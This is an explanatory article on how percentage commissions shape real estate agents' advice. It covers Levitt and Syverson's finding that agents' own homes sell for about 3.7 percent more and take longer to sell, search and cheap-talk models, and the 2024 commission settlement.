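# Real estate agents selling their own homes and their clients' homes: the percentage commission, the evidence, and AI delegates paid per deal

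## How home sellers hire and pay real estate agents

Home sellers in the United States usually hire a real estate agent and pay the agent a percentage of the sale price. When agents sell their own homes, they have the same knowledge but keep nearly all of the money. Economists have compared the two kinds of sale to study whether agents do as well for their clients as for themselves and, where they do not, whether the percentage commission is the reason.

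### The parties and their shared database

In most sales, the seller and the buyer each have an agent. The seller's agent, called the listing agent, advises on the asking price, advertises the house, shows it to visitors and negotiates over offers. According to the Richmond Fed's *Real Estate Commissions and Home Search Efficiency*, buyers' agents typically show houses for free and collect 3 percent of the price of the home the client buys. Each agent works under a brokerage firm, which takes part of what the agent earns.

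The two sides find each other through a Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a regional database in which agents list homes for sale. An entry gives the address, the asking price, the rooms and fittings, a written description and, later, the date and price of the sale. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, used the archive of the MLS that serves the Chicago area. The archive also records whether the agent has an ownership interest in the house, which they needed to tell agents' own homes from their clients'. Agents type in the details themselves and nobody checks them, and the two economists counted more than fifty different entries under air conditioning alone. The archive omits homes for sale by owner (FSBO), whose owners hire no listing agent.

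Until 2024, the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade association, required listing agents to include in each MLS entry an offer of commission to the buyer's agent. The seller paid both agents out of the sale proceeds, so buyers seldom saw what their own agent was paid, although they may have covered part of it through a higher price.

Americans buy and sell more than 5 million homes in an average year, for a total of about $1.5 trillion. Commissions and related costs came to $170 billion in 2024, or 0.6 percent of U.S. GDP, according to an official estimate cited in *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve research note (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025).

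### Where a 6 percent commission goes

The standard example in the research is a house that sells for $300,000 at a 6 percent commission. The seller pays $18,000, split equally between the buyer's side and the listing side. The listing agent gives about half of the listing side's $9,000 to the brokerage firm and keeps about $4,500, or 1.5 percent of the price. The NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a plain-language summary of Levitt and Syverson's work, describes the same split.

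Every step in this division is a percentage, so each extra dollar of the price is split the same way as the rest. If the house sells for $1,000 more, the seller keeps another $940 and the listing agent another $15. The agent's marginal share, the part of each extra dollar that he or she personally keeps, is about 1.5 cents. But the listing agent typically pays for much of the advertising and gives up evenings and weekends for showings and open houses, whatever the house sells for.

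The figure of 1.5 cents is a rough convention. Some firms charge their agents a fixed fee and let them keep the whole 3 percent, so those agents earn 3 cents from each extra dollar of the sale price.

### Commission levels and the 2024 settlement

Six percent is also a historical figure, from the period that the main studies cover. Levitt and Syverson's sales run from 1992 to 2002. Banerjee and Paciorek tracked the rates that MLS listings advertised to buyers' agents and found that the average fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent in 2023, when their data end. In 2002 the offers clustered tightly at 3 percent. By 2022 many more sellers were offering 2 or 2.5 percent, though 3 percent was still the most common rate, and about half of all listings around New York City offered exactly 2 percent.

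Banerjee and Paciorek estimate that rising house prices can account for more than half of that decline. An agent can accept a lower percentage on a more expensive house and still earn more. The median price almost doubled after inflation between 1995 and the early 2020s, so the fee on a typical home rose considerably even as the rate gradually fell. The MLS never recorded what the seller paid on the listing side, which limits what their data can show about listing agents. Economists generally assume that this amount matched the buyer's side, because an even split was customary.

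Lawsuits by home sellers ended the rule that sellers must advertise a payment to the buyer's agent. The sellers argued that the rule kept commissions high. A seller who offered less than the going rate had reason to fear steering, in which buyers' agents direct their clients away from homes whose sellers pay the agent less. In October 2023 a Missouri jury ordered the NAR and two large brokerages to pay $1.78 billion. The NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million, and other firms' payments brought the total above $1 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement on August 19, 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court upholds big real estate settlement despite class members' objections*, Reuters).

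Since the rules changed in August 2024, listing agents may no longer use the MLS to advertise a payment to buyers' agents, and sellers no longer have to pay the buyer's agent. Buyers must now sign an agreement with their own agent that states what the agent will earn and how.

So far the new rules have had almost no measured effect on commission rates. The average commission for buyers' agents in completed sales, as tracked by the brokerage Redfin, reached a high of 2.51 percent in early 2023 and has not returned to that level, according to Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025). It fell to 2.36 percent in the quarter when the new rules began. A year later it had risen to 2.42 percent, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules*. On a $300,000 house, the drop from 2.51 to 2.36 percent lowers the commission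 by $450, and the later rise adds back $180.

Redfin's series tracks rates before and after the rules changed but has no unaffected market for comparison, so it cannot show what rates would have been under the old rules. Redfin attributes the rebound to slow sales, which let buyers insist that the seller pay the buyer's agent. The sample includes only homes that Redfin's agents listed and deals that Redfin referred to partner agents, some thousands a quarter.

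Fifteen states had introduced one of the three changes, written agreements between buyers and their agents, before the settlement, some as early as the 1990s. Banerjee and Paciorek compared advertised rates before and after each state acted and found a difference of 0.03 percentage points, well within the statistical noise. That result is little evidence about the effects of the other two changes, which no state in their data had tried. In a 2025 working paper that they cite, G. H. Kim predicts that separating the two agents' pay, together with fees set by the market, would cut commissions by at least half.

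Reports from 2026 show no such fall in commissions. *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms* (Han, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Alloy Advisors of $23,000 in commissions on a $400,000 resale, or 5.75 percent. A January paper from the Consumer Policy Center, an advocacy group, found rates and practices largely unchanged, according to *‘Inflated’ agent fees cost consumers thousands, report claims* (Real Estate News, 2026). *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (Ostrowski, 2026), a December article on the finance site Bankrate, explains why the savings had still not arrived.

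One reason may be that few sellers bargain. *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions* (Dickerson 2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 500 recent sellers in which only 33 percent of those with an agent had asked for a lower rate. Of those who asked, 93 percent got one, and nearly half of the successful ones saved at least one percentage point. Among all respondents, 59 percent did not know that they could decline to pay the buyer's agent, and 65 percent had interviewed only one agent before hiring. Clever Real Estate, which ran the survey, makes its money by matching sellers with agents at reduced rates, so it benefits if sellers believe that asking works. The success rate probably also overstates how well asking would work for the average seller, since sellers whose houses are easy to sell are the most likely to ask, and 39 percent of respondents said they had won a discount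 by arguing that their house would be easy to sell.

The settlement still lets listing agents earn a percentage of the sale price, and that affects their incentives more than these small changes in the rate. If the listing side still matches the buyer's side at 2.42 percent, and the firm still takes half, the agent now keeps about 1.2 cents of each extra dollar in the sale price. Alloy's 5.75 percent implies 1.4 cents. Either way, the historical figure of 1.5 cents slightly overstates what a listing agent gains today from a higher price.

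### Principals, agents and residual claimants

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot fully see what the agent does or knows. When a homeowner hires a listing agent to sell a home, the homeowner is the principal and the listing agent is the agent.

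Mark Nadel, who wrote the Consumer Policy Center's paper, gives a simple example, which Real Estate News repeats. One agent sells a house worth about $400,000 for $390,000. Another works hard and sells it for $410,000, but earns only about 5 percent more. If the agent keeps 1.5 cents of each additional dollar, the extra $20,000 brings the agent $300 and the client $18,800.

The listing agent generally knows more than the client about what the house is worth and how quickly buyers are likely to come, and this knowledge is a large part of what the client is paying for. When the agent recommends accepting an offer, the client has no good way to check whether a better one was likely. Levitt and Syverson argue that a client can know the advice favors a quick sale and still do best by following it, because biased advice from a well-informed agent can be better than the client's own guess.

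Many experts are in this position. A mechanic may recommend replacing an engine that needs one new part, and a lawyer may charge for a simple will that the client could have drawn up with the same software. Real estate is unusual because agents sometimes sell their own homes, so researchers can compare those sales with the ones they handle for clients. No one can compare the operations surgeons recommend to patients with the ones they would choose in the patient's place and at their own expense, because surgeons do not operate on themselves.

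When agents sell their own homes, they become what economists call the residual claimant, the person who keeps what is left after everyone else takes an agreed share. On a client's house, the client is the residual claimant and keeps 94 cents of each extra dollar, while the listing agent gets 1.5 cents under the usual split. An agent who lists their own house under that split gets both amounts, so their reward for a higher price is more than sixty times as large, though they bring the same skill and local knowledge to both sales. Levitt and Syverson used agents' sales of their own homes as the benchmark for undistorted advice, and found that these homes sold for about 3.7 percent more than comparable client-owned homes.

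### How researchers compare unlike houses

A good deal hangs on the word "comparable". Agents tend to live in larger and newer houses than their neighbors, with more bathrooms and fireplaces, and those houses would sell for more whoever owned them. To separate the owner from the house, researchers use a hedonic regression, a statistical model that explains a home's price by its characteristics, its location and its date of sale. Levitt and Syverson's version has this form:

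log(price) = β × (agent-owned) + γ × (characteristics) + (city-and-year effect) + (block effect) + error

The term "agent-owned" equals 1 if the agent owns the house and 0 if a client does. The model uses the logarithm of the price, so its coefficients are roughly percentage differences in price. The coefficient β is the agent-owned premium, the percentage by which agents' homes sell for more than similar client-owned homes. The model estimates the coefficients for all characteristics at once from tens of thousands of sales. In the Chicago suburbs, a fourth bedroom was associated with a 6.1 percent higher price, and central air conditioning with a 6.8 percent higher price.

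Suppose that an agent's four-bedroom house with central air sells for 16 percent more than a client's three-bedroom house without it, and the houses are otherwise alike. In the model, the extra bedroom and central air together account for about 13 percent. The remaining 2 to 3 percent could be due to ownership or chance, and the effect of chance averages out over enough sales.

Location is harder to describe in a list of features. A block may be desirable for its school, its quiet or its distance from a train station, and no database records all of that. A fixed effect addresses this by controlling for everything constant about a given block, house, seller or agent. In the equation above, each block has its own baseline price level, so the model compares houses only with others on the same block.

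In an invented example, nine clients on a modest street sell their homes for $200,000 each, and one agent sells their own for $206,000. On a richer street, five clients sell for $400,000 each and five agents for $412,000 each. On average, the agents' homes sell for 39 percent more than the clients' homes, mostly because agents are more likely to live on the richer street. Within each street the gap is 3 percent, which is what a regression with a fixed effect for each street estimates.

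Researchers can also use fixed effects for houses or agents. A fixed effect for each house compares sales of the same house at different times, and one for each agent compares the agent's own home with the homes that agent sold for clients. Each fixed effect removes only what stays constant within its group. A block fixed effect controls for the school and the train station, but if the agent's kitchen is better than the kitchen next door and the MLS entry does not show it, the estimated agent-owned premium will include the value of the better kitchen.

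## Theory: what a percentage commission rewards

A listing agent who keeps 1.5 cents of each extra dollar has some reason to want a higher price, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on what waiting costs the agent. Levitt and Syverson give an example in which keeping a house on the market costs the agent $200 a week in advertising, showings and time that could have gone to other work. At 1.5 percent, another week is worthwhile for the agent only if it raises the price by more than $13,333.

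On a $300,000 house, that is a gain of over 4 percent in one week. A homeowner who could count on it would much prefer to wait, while the listing agent would be indifferent. The $200 is an assumption, and the price rise the agent needs to break even is proportional to it. An agent who loses only $50 a week by waiting needs a rise of $3,333.

### How the share magnifies the cost of waiting

Let s be the agent's marginal share and c the agent's weekly cost. If the house sells at price P after t weeks, the agent ends up with

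s × P − c × t

Dividing by s does not change which choice is best for the agent, and it gives

P − (c/s) × t

An owner who kept the full price and paid c/s for each week of waiting would have the same payoff. The listing agent therefore acts as if waiting cost c/s a week, or $13,333 in the example.

A small share does not by itself distort the agent's choice of price. *The Impatient Salesperson and the Delegation of Pricing Authority* (Lazear, 2014) points out that the price that maximizes a seller's profit also maximizes any fixed fraction of that profit. If the agent received 1.5 percent of the price and bore 1.5 percent of all the costs of waiting, c/s would equal the full cost of waiting, and the agent would want to wait exactly as long as a sole owner would. The distortion comes from costs that the agent bears in full while receiving only a share of the proceeds.

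Levitt and Syverson compare the arrangement to sharecropping, in which a farmer typically gives half the crop to the landowner. Economists have long suspected that sharecroppers hold back effort and investment. Adam Smith, quoted in lecture slides from NYU, remarked that such farmers could never have an interest in spending their own savings on improving the land. By the c/s formula, a sharecropper treats $200 worth of extra work as if it cost $400, while the listing agent treats it as if it cost $13,333. Sharecroppers also tend to work for the same landowner repeatedly, whereas home sales are often one-off deals.

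Unlike a crop, which depends mostly on the farmer's work, a house has most of its value before the agent arrives, so half the price of a $300,000 house would be an absurd fee. A client could in principle pay the agent nothing on the first $280,000 and a large share of anything above it. Levitt and Syverson see no obvious reason, apart from simplicity, to pay a commission on the part of the price that any sale would bring. But they also note that the client would have to know where to set the threshold, and the agent knows that better.

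### An illustrative search for a buyer

To illustrate the formula with prices and waiting times, suppose that a house attracts one offer a week, equally likely to fall anywhere between $280,000 and $320,000, and that buyers do not return once turned down. The seller faces the same prospects every week, and so does best with a constant reservation price R, the lowest offer the seller will accept. Riley and Zeckhauser, in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, reach a related conclusion about haggling: a seller who meets buyers one at a time, and can commit to a policy, should quote each a single take-it-or-leave-it price.

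To find R, compare the cost of another week with what it can bring. The next offer exceeds R with probability (320,000 − R)/40,000, and when it does, it exceeds R by (320,000 − R)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from waiting, and the best R makes that gain equal to the cost:

c/s = (320,000 − R)² / 80,000

An agent selling their own home keeps roughly all of each extra dollar, so s is 1. Each week on the market costs the agent $700, which is the same $200 of selling costs plus $500 for interest, taxes and upkeep. The agent then accepts only offers of about $312,500 or more. Only 19 percent of offers reach that level, so a sale takes 5.3 weeks on average, at an average price of about $316,300.

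When the same agent decides for a client, the client bears the $500 cost, but s, the agent's share of each extra dollar, drops to 0.015. The agent now accepts any offer above about $287,300, or 82 percent of offers. The table also shows the policy that a fully informed client would choose, and the policy of an agent who keeps 3 cents of each extra dollar instead of 1.5.

| Who chooses the reservation price | c | s | c/s | Reservation price | Average sale price | Average wait |
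|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, for own home | $700 | 1 | $700 | $312,500 | $316,300 | 5.3 weeks |
| Fully informed client | $500 | 0.94 | $532 | $313,500 | $316,700 | 6.1 weeks |
| Agent, for a client | $200 | 0.015 | $13,333 | $287,300 | $303,700 | 1.2 weeks |
| Agent with a 3-cent share, for a client | $200 | 0.03 | $6,667 | $296,900 | $308,500 | 1.7 weeks |

After the commission and the weekly $500, the client ends up with about $9,800 less under the agent's policy than under the client's own. The agent gains only about $785 after costs, so the client loses more than twelve dollars for each dollar the agent gains.

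In this example the agent's own home sells for 4.1 percent more than the client's, but that figure depends on the invented spread of offers. If offers ranged only from $290,000 to $310,000, waiting another week would add just $10,000 on average, even to the lowest possible offer. That is less than $13,333, so the agent would accept any first offer for a client, and the gap in average price would shrink to about 2.5 percent.

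### What the owner still has without a sale

Lazear identifies another reason for owners and commission sellers to disagree, one that would remain even if selling took no effort. They have different fallbacks, meaning what each party still has if the current negotiation breaks down. An owner who does not sell still has the item, while the commission seller has nothing.

In the simplest version of Lazear's model, one customer looks at the item and buys it if it is worth more to them than the price. Let A be the value to the owner of keeping the item, G(R) the probability that a customer values it at less than R, and g(R) the corresponding density. The owner's best price is

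R = A + [1 − G(R)] / g(R)

and the commission seller's best price is

R* = [1 − G(R*)] / g(R*)

An owner and a seller on commission prefer different prices only because the owner considers what the item is worth to them unsold. If a painting is worth $400 to its owner, and a customer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the owner should ask $700, which gives a 30 percent chance of a sale. A seller on commission prefers to ask $500, which gives a 50 percent chance. The commission rate does not appear in the formula for the seller's preferred price, so raising the rate from 5 to 50 percent would leave that price at $500.

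Giving the salesperson more time narrows the gap between the salesperson's price and the owner's. A salesperson who can try again with another customer gives up that chance by selling today, and so asks for more. The salesperson's price is still lower than the owner's, because the salesperson ignores what the item would be worth if it went unsold and would rather avoid the work of another attempt.

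Lazear shows that the owner can remove the conflict by paying the salesperson as if the salesperson had bought the item. The salesperson would receive the full sale price, and the fixed payments would be set so that a sale also costs the salesperson the same A that the owner gives up. A real estate agent instead gets a small percentage of the price after a sale and nothing otherwise. Lazear expects owners who pay this way to keep control of the price, and home sellers almost always do. A listing agent needs the client's authorization to accept an offer, so an agent who wants a quick sale has to persuade the client.

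### Why a client may follow biased advice

The search example assumes that the client does whatever the agent recommends. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why even a client who understands the commission can be wrong to ignore the agent's advice.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker does not. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts. Sending the message does not itself make either side better or worse off. Both know that the adviser prefers a somewhat different action than the decision-maker does. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone, the message reveals only a range within which the truth lies. When the two sides' preferences are closer, the adviser conveys more information in the best available equilibrium, and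 the decision-maker is better off.

Wolitzky (2024) works through a standard case in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The truth is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action and that side's ideal. If the adviser's ideal differs from the decision-maker's by b, each range must be 4b wider than the one before it. This limits how many ranges fit on the scale, and fewer fit when the bias is larger.

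In an invented example, a client's best asking price is between $400,000 and $500,000. The agent knows the figure but would like the client to ask $10,000 less. If the client believed exact figures, the agent would understate the best price by $10,000, so only a rougher statement can be credible. The agent can report whether the best price is above or below $470,000, and the client then asks the middle of the reported range, which is $485,000 if the report is "above" and $435,000 if it is "below".

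The agent has no reason to lie about this. If the best price for the client is $470,000, the agent would like $460,000, which is equally far from $435,000 and $485,000. The agent therefore prefers the high message when the client's best price is above $470,000 and the low message when it is below. Advice reduces the client's typical (root-mean-square) error from about $29,000 to about $18,000. The low range is wider because the agent is tempted to overuse the low message, which makes that message less informative. If the agent wanted a price at least $25,000 below the client's best price, no message could be credible and the client would do as well without advice.

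Levitt and Syverson apply the idea to a simpler message, advice to accept or reject an offer. Suppose a client has an offer, and waiting a week is equally likely to raise the price by $20,000, raise it by $5,000 or lower it by $15,000. The agent knows which will happen. If another week costs the agent $200 and the agent earns 1.5 cents of each dollar of the price, the agent recommends waiting only for the $20,000, which would add $300 to the commission. An extra $5,000 would add $75, so the agent recommends accepting.

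A client who hears "accept" knows that waiting is equally likely to bring $5,000 more or $15,000 less, so accepting is better by $5,000 on average. A client who hears "wait" should certainly wait. Leaving aside the client's own holding costs, a client without advice would always wait. Compared with always waiting, following the biased advice gains the client an average of $3,333 per offer, while honest advice would gain $5,000. The bias therefore costs the client a third of what the agent's knowledge could have been worth, but the client still does best to follow the advice.

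An agent who wants the client to accept an adequate offer has an incentive to describe it as superb, so a client who understands this ignores the praise. Money would be more convincing, and Levitt and Syverson suggest that an agent could reveal a really good offer by promising to pay the client extra for accepting it.

The argument fails if the agent would recommend every offer. Wolitzky notes that when an adviser always wants the same action, the client can learn nothing from the advice. The agent in the search example with offers between $290,000 and $310,000 is in this position, so a rational client should disregard what the agent says. Biased advice can influence such a client only if the agent knows much more than the client and sometimes wants to wait. Levitt and Syverson accordingly predict that the agent-owned premium will be larger where the agent's information advantage is larger.

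A trusting client who had never thought about the commission would accept the same offers as the calculating client in the model, so sale prices alone cannot show whether clients recognize the bias in the advice. Few sellers get a second opinion, which fits trust somewhat better. Levitt and Syverson are surprised that more sellers do not hire an independent appraiser, who charges fairly little and has no stake in the price, though they acknowledge that appraisers may know local values less well than agents do.

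### Effort that the client cannot see

Much of the earlier theory was about effort rather than advice. A client can see that a house is listed, but not how many calls the agent made or how well the agent showed it. An agent who does all of that work but receives a small part of the benefit will stop too soon. In the search example, an owner who could get two offers a week instead of one, at no extra weekly cost, would sell for about $1,100 more on average and in 3.8 weeks instead of 5.3.

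Zorn and Larsen (1986), in *The Incentive Effects of Flat‐Fee and Percentage Commissions for Real Estate Brokers*, found that neither form of commission fully aligns the agent's interests with the owner's, and that under plausible assumptions the two give equivalent incentives. They also found that an owner who employs an agent may do best to list at a lower price than if the agent's interests matched the owner's perfectly. A literature review in *Optimal Compensation and Value Added in Commercial Real Estate Brokerage* (2016) explains that because effort is costly to monitor, the owner gives up some of the price to bring the agent's interests closer to the owner's. If so, clients' homes could sell for less than agents' own even when no agent misleads a client.

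A model in the same 2016 paper helps explain why owners tie an agent's pay to the sale price. In the model, better offers are progressively harder for the agent to find. An owner who knew what the property was worth could name the offer to be found and pay a fixed sum for finding it. When only the agent knows the value, the best contract pays a percentage that rises with the price. Contracts from a large commercial brokerage firm fit this pattern, with commission rates that step up above set prices. The paper suggests that residential agents need weaker incentives because they mostly wait for buyers to arrive through the MLS.

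Anglin and Arnott (1991), in *Residential Real Estate Brokerage as a Principal-Agent Problem*, used the theory to predict what a contract between a home seller and an agent should contain, but many of the predicted features do not appear in real contracts. Anglin and Arnott judged that the standard commission is poor at both spreading risk and motivating agents. It may survive partly because of factors that the standard theory leaves out, such as the cost of writing complicated contracts and the need for terms that work in many situations.

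They also asked why so few dealers buy houses outright and resell them, as dealers do with used cars, and found no compelling answer. Levitt and Syverson propose one. A dealer would keep the full gain from a higher resale price, but would pay roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month in interest on a $200,000 house. Over three to six months, that comes to $3,000 to $9,000, which could exceed what a client loses when an agent works on commission. The house might also stand empty until it sold.

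The conflict also changes over the life of a listing, since listing contracts usually expire. Geltner, Kluger and Miller (1991) solved a model of this numerically in *Optimal Price and Selling Effort from the Perspectives of the Broker and Seller*. They found that agents in the model work harder as the expiration date approaches, and called this "rational procrastination". The conflict over effort may be serious early in the contract and is small or absent near the end.

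The conflict over the reservation price, by contrast, grows as the contract nears its end. An agent who expects to lose the listing tomorrow expects to earn nothing if the client rejects today's offer. In the search example, even the lowest possible offer of $280,000 would bring that agent $4,200, while the client could relist the house and wait for more. Geltner and colleagues found that shorter contracts make this conflict worse, even though a time limit makes agents work harder. A client who signs a short contract to make the agent work harder should therefore be most skeptical of advice to accept an offer in the contract's last weeks.

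### Whether competition can make the percentage efficient

The percentage commission performs much better in some models. In *The Principal‐Agent Relationship in Real Estate Brokerage Services*, Arnold (1992) compared a percentage, a flat fee and consignment in a sequential search model of the same general kind as the example above. Of the three, only the percentage could lead the agent to follow the policy that is best for the owner.

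The c/s formula shows when this can happen. In the example, the client's ratio of weekly cost to share is $532. A listing agent with a 1.5-cent share has the same ratio, and so the same reservation price, if waiting costs the agent about $8 a week. An agent who has put the house on the MLS and is only waiting for calls might have costs that low for a while, but one who gives up weekends to show it would not. Arnold likewise found that the best contract depends on the costs of owning the house while it is for sale and on how heavily the owner and the agent each discount future money.

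Williams (1998), in *Agency and Brokerage of Real Assets in Competitive Equilibrium*, models a large, stable market where all agents charge the same percentage. In this model, there is no conflict of interest, and agents spend as much time selling each client's property as they would selling their own. Miceli, Pancak and Sirmans (2006), in *Is the Compensation Model for Real Estate Brokers Obsolete?*, single out this result as an exception to most earlier theory, in which agents do too little.

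Unlike the standard models, Williams's model assumes that agents who work harder on a listing give up time they could spend finding new clients. In the formula, c then partly consists of the commissions they could have earned on other houses. If every agent's percentage fell by half, an hour spent looking for clients would also be worth half as much, so c/s need not rise. A low commission rate across the whole market is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the $13,333 figure suggests.

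The result depends on strong conditions, however. Williams assumes a market in a steady state and contracts that specify the asking price. He states the result in terms of time and effort, so it does not settle what an agent will advise when an offer comes in below the asking price. The model implies that agents treat clients' property like their own, so they should get similar prices for comparable houses. A substantial premium on agent-owned houses that is not due to the houses themselves would count against the model.

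Fisher and Yavas reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Real Estate Brokerage* (2003), a conference paper that became *A Case for Percentage Commission Contracts* (2010). Through the MLS, many agents look for a buyer for the same house, but only the successful ones are paid. This encourages too much effort, because part of what one agent gains by working harder is lost by the others, as when companies race to be first with an invention. A percentage commission on its own encourages too little effort. Fisher and Yavas prove that the two effects can cancel out, so that total effort is what the seller would want.

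They prove that this can happen, not that it does in any actual market, since the two errors need not be the same size. The agents are also racing to find buyers. Once a buyer has made an offer, competition among agents does not directly raise the listing agent's 1.5-cent share or lower the cost of another week.

Competition among agents can also be wasteful. Williams finds that too many agents enter the business, because time spent competing for clients produces nothing for sellers as a group. Miceli and colleagues trace a similar waste to splitting the commission between the listing agent and the agent who finds the buyer. In their model, money spent on winning listings only changes who collects the commission, while money spent on finding buyers makes a sale more likely. They conclude that the agent who finds the buyer should receive the whole commission. This would end the competition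 for listings but would not improve the listing agent's advice on price.

### What the rival explanations predict

If agents' own homes sell for more, biased advice is only one possible reason. Agents might also work harder on their own homes, own better houses or be more patient than their clients. All four explanations predict a higher price, so Levitt and Syverson used time on market, the number of days between listing a home and selling it, to distinguish them. They found that agents' own homes took 9.5 days longer to sell.

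That is hard to explain by effort alone, since extra effort should bring buyers sooner. Evidence on busy agents is consistent with this. *Agent Listing Inventory and Sales Performance Study 2013* (2014), which used listings from 1999 to 2009 on an East Coast MLS, found that houses tend to sell for less and take substantially longer when the agent has more listings. Slow sales also leave an agent with more listings, so the effect on time is harder to isolate than the effect on price. Effort and advice may both matter. If agents work harder on their own homes and also hold out for more, the extra effort would hide part of the delay caused by holding out.

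Levitt and Syverson also expect better houses to sell faster, and Anglin (1994), in *Contracts for the Sale of Residential Real Estate*, derives the same prediction from a model in which the contract terms are equal. But in Levitt and Syverson's own regression, with the other recorded features held fixed, four-bedroom houses took about 11 days longer to sell than three-bedroom houses, and houses with four or more bathrooms took about 49 days longer than those with one. Features that raise the price can also appeal to fewer buyers. An unrecorded feature of agents' homes could therefore raise both the price and the time on market, much as biased advice would.

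If agents were more patient than their clients, their own homes would sell later and for more, which biased advice also predicts. But a client who refused to wait 9.5 days for the 3.7 percent premium that Levitt and Syverson estimated would have to discount the future at about 140 percent a year, the rate r that solves (1 + r/365)^9.5 = 1.037. Few people are that impatient in general, though a seller with a fixed moving date might be for a few weeks. Biased advice also predicts a larger premium where clients know less about local prices, and a difference in patience gives no particular reason to expect that.

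| Explanation | Price of agents' own homes, compared with clients' | Time on market of agents' own homes | Where the price gap should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice to clients | Higher | Longer | Where clients know least about local values |
| Low effort for clients | Higher | Shorter | Where a sale depends most on the agent's work |
| Better houses | Higher | Shorter if the unrecorded features appeal to most buyers, longer if they appeal to few | Where MLS entries leave out the most |
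| Greater patience among agents | Higher | Longer | Where clients are in the greatest hurry |

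## Agents' own homes compared with their clients' homes

Levitt and Syverson tested the theory on about 98,000 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs from 1992 to 2002. Agents owned about 3,330 of these houses, or 3.4 percent. Levitt and Syverson estimated that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more than clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. These main estimates are the same in their 2005 working paper and their 2008 journal article.

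They chose the largest suburbs where most listings were detached houses and few sales involved new construction. They left out any house that sold twice within three years, because the first buyer might have renovated it for resale. People who renovate houses for resale often hold a real estate license, which gives them better access to properties and lets them collect commissions. An MLS entry may not list all their improvements. The results did not depend on this exclusion.

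### From the raw gap to 3.7 percent

Agents' homes sold for about 13 percent more than other homes sold in the same city and year, and took 24 days longer to sell. The table shows how these gaps shrink as each row adds controls for more features to the regression in the row above. The last column subtracts the cost of the extra wait, at a discount rate of 20 percent a year.

| Controls in the regression | Agent-owned premium | Extra days on the market | Premium minus the cost of waiting |
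|---|---|---|---|
| City and year | 12.8% | 24.2 | |
| Size: bedrooms, bathrooms, other rooms, garage | 4.8% | 16.9 | 3.9% |
| Age, style, exterior, fittings, and the listing agent's number of sales | 4.2% | 11.0 | 3.6% |
| Words in the written description | 3.8% | 10.3 | 3.2% |
| A fixed effect for each block | 3.7% | 9.5 | 3.2% |

Size alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the price gap. All the later controls lower the premium by only another 1.1 percentage points, although many of them are good predictors of price. They include about sixty words and phrases from the listing descriptions. Houses whose descriptions mentioned granite sold for about 9 percent more than otherwise similar houses, and those with the word "foreclosure" sold for about 14 percent less. "Fantastic" and "charming" made almost no difference. The estimate for time on market is less stable, falling by nearly half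 between the second row and the last.

With so many sales, chance could move the final price estimate only a little. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.1 to 4.3 percent for the premium and about 5 to 14 days for the delay. These intervals do not account for features that the MLS did not record. When Levitt and Syverson checked for the effect of such features, the premium fell to between 2.9 and 3.4 percent.

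The median house in the sample sold for $208,000, so a premium of 3.7 percent is about $7,700. A listing agent who receives 1.5 percent of the sale price would have earned only about $115 of that. If clients do sell too cheaply, most of the money they lose goes to the buyers.

The price comparison covers only homes that sold, so it omits owners who held out for a high price and then gave up. This makes holding out look somewhat more profitable than it is. About 22 percent of the homes listed in the Chicago data came off the market without a sale, and agents' own listings were slightly less likely to sell than other listings. When the days that unsold homes spent on the market are included, agents' own homes took 135 days per sale, and other homes took 111. Levitt and Syverson also modeled the chance of a sale, taking withdrawn listings into account, and again found that agents' homes took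 longer to sell.

Agents also set higher asking prices for their own homes, so any bias in their advice to clients could begin with the asking price.

### Why the cost of waiting does not explain the premium

A client would gain by waiting for the higher price unless their discount rate were above about 140 percent a year. At a rate of 20 percent, waiting 9.5 days longer costs about 0.5 percent of the price, or $1,100 on the median house, which leaves a premium of 3.2 percent. Levitt and Syverson consider 20 percent extremely high, though earlier research on home sellers had found similar rates.

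The earlier search example supports the same conclusion. At its holding cost of $500 a week, an extra 9.5 days on the market would cost the owner of a $300,000 house about $680, less than the $11,100 gained from a 3.7 percent higher price.

Unsold listings could make the real delay longer than 9.5 days. Even if it were 24 days, the gap in days on the market per sale before adjusting for differences between the houses, a client would need a discount rate of about 55 percent a year to turn down the extra money.

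Waiting is risky because the next offer may be worse, but Levitt and Syverson see little reason to expect clients to be more cautious than agents. When local house prices fall, agents lose commission income as well as value in their own homes, so they have at least as much reason for caution as other owners. Levitt and Syverson also suggest that some of the impatience earlier researchers attributed to home sellers may come from agents who persuade them to sell quickly.

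### Where agents know more than their clients

Levitt and Syverson predicted that the premium grows with the agent's information advantage. They tested this by comparing blocks of varied houses with blocks of uniform ones, the years before and after the internet spread, and sales with and without a separate agent for the buyer.

| Group of sales | Agent-owned premium | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
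| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Blocks with moderately varied houses | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| Homes listed in 1992–1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| Homes listed in 1996–1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Homes listed in 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Sales with no separate buyer's agent | 5.2% | |
| Sales with a separate buyer's agent | 3.3% | |

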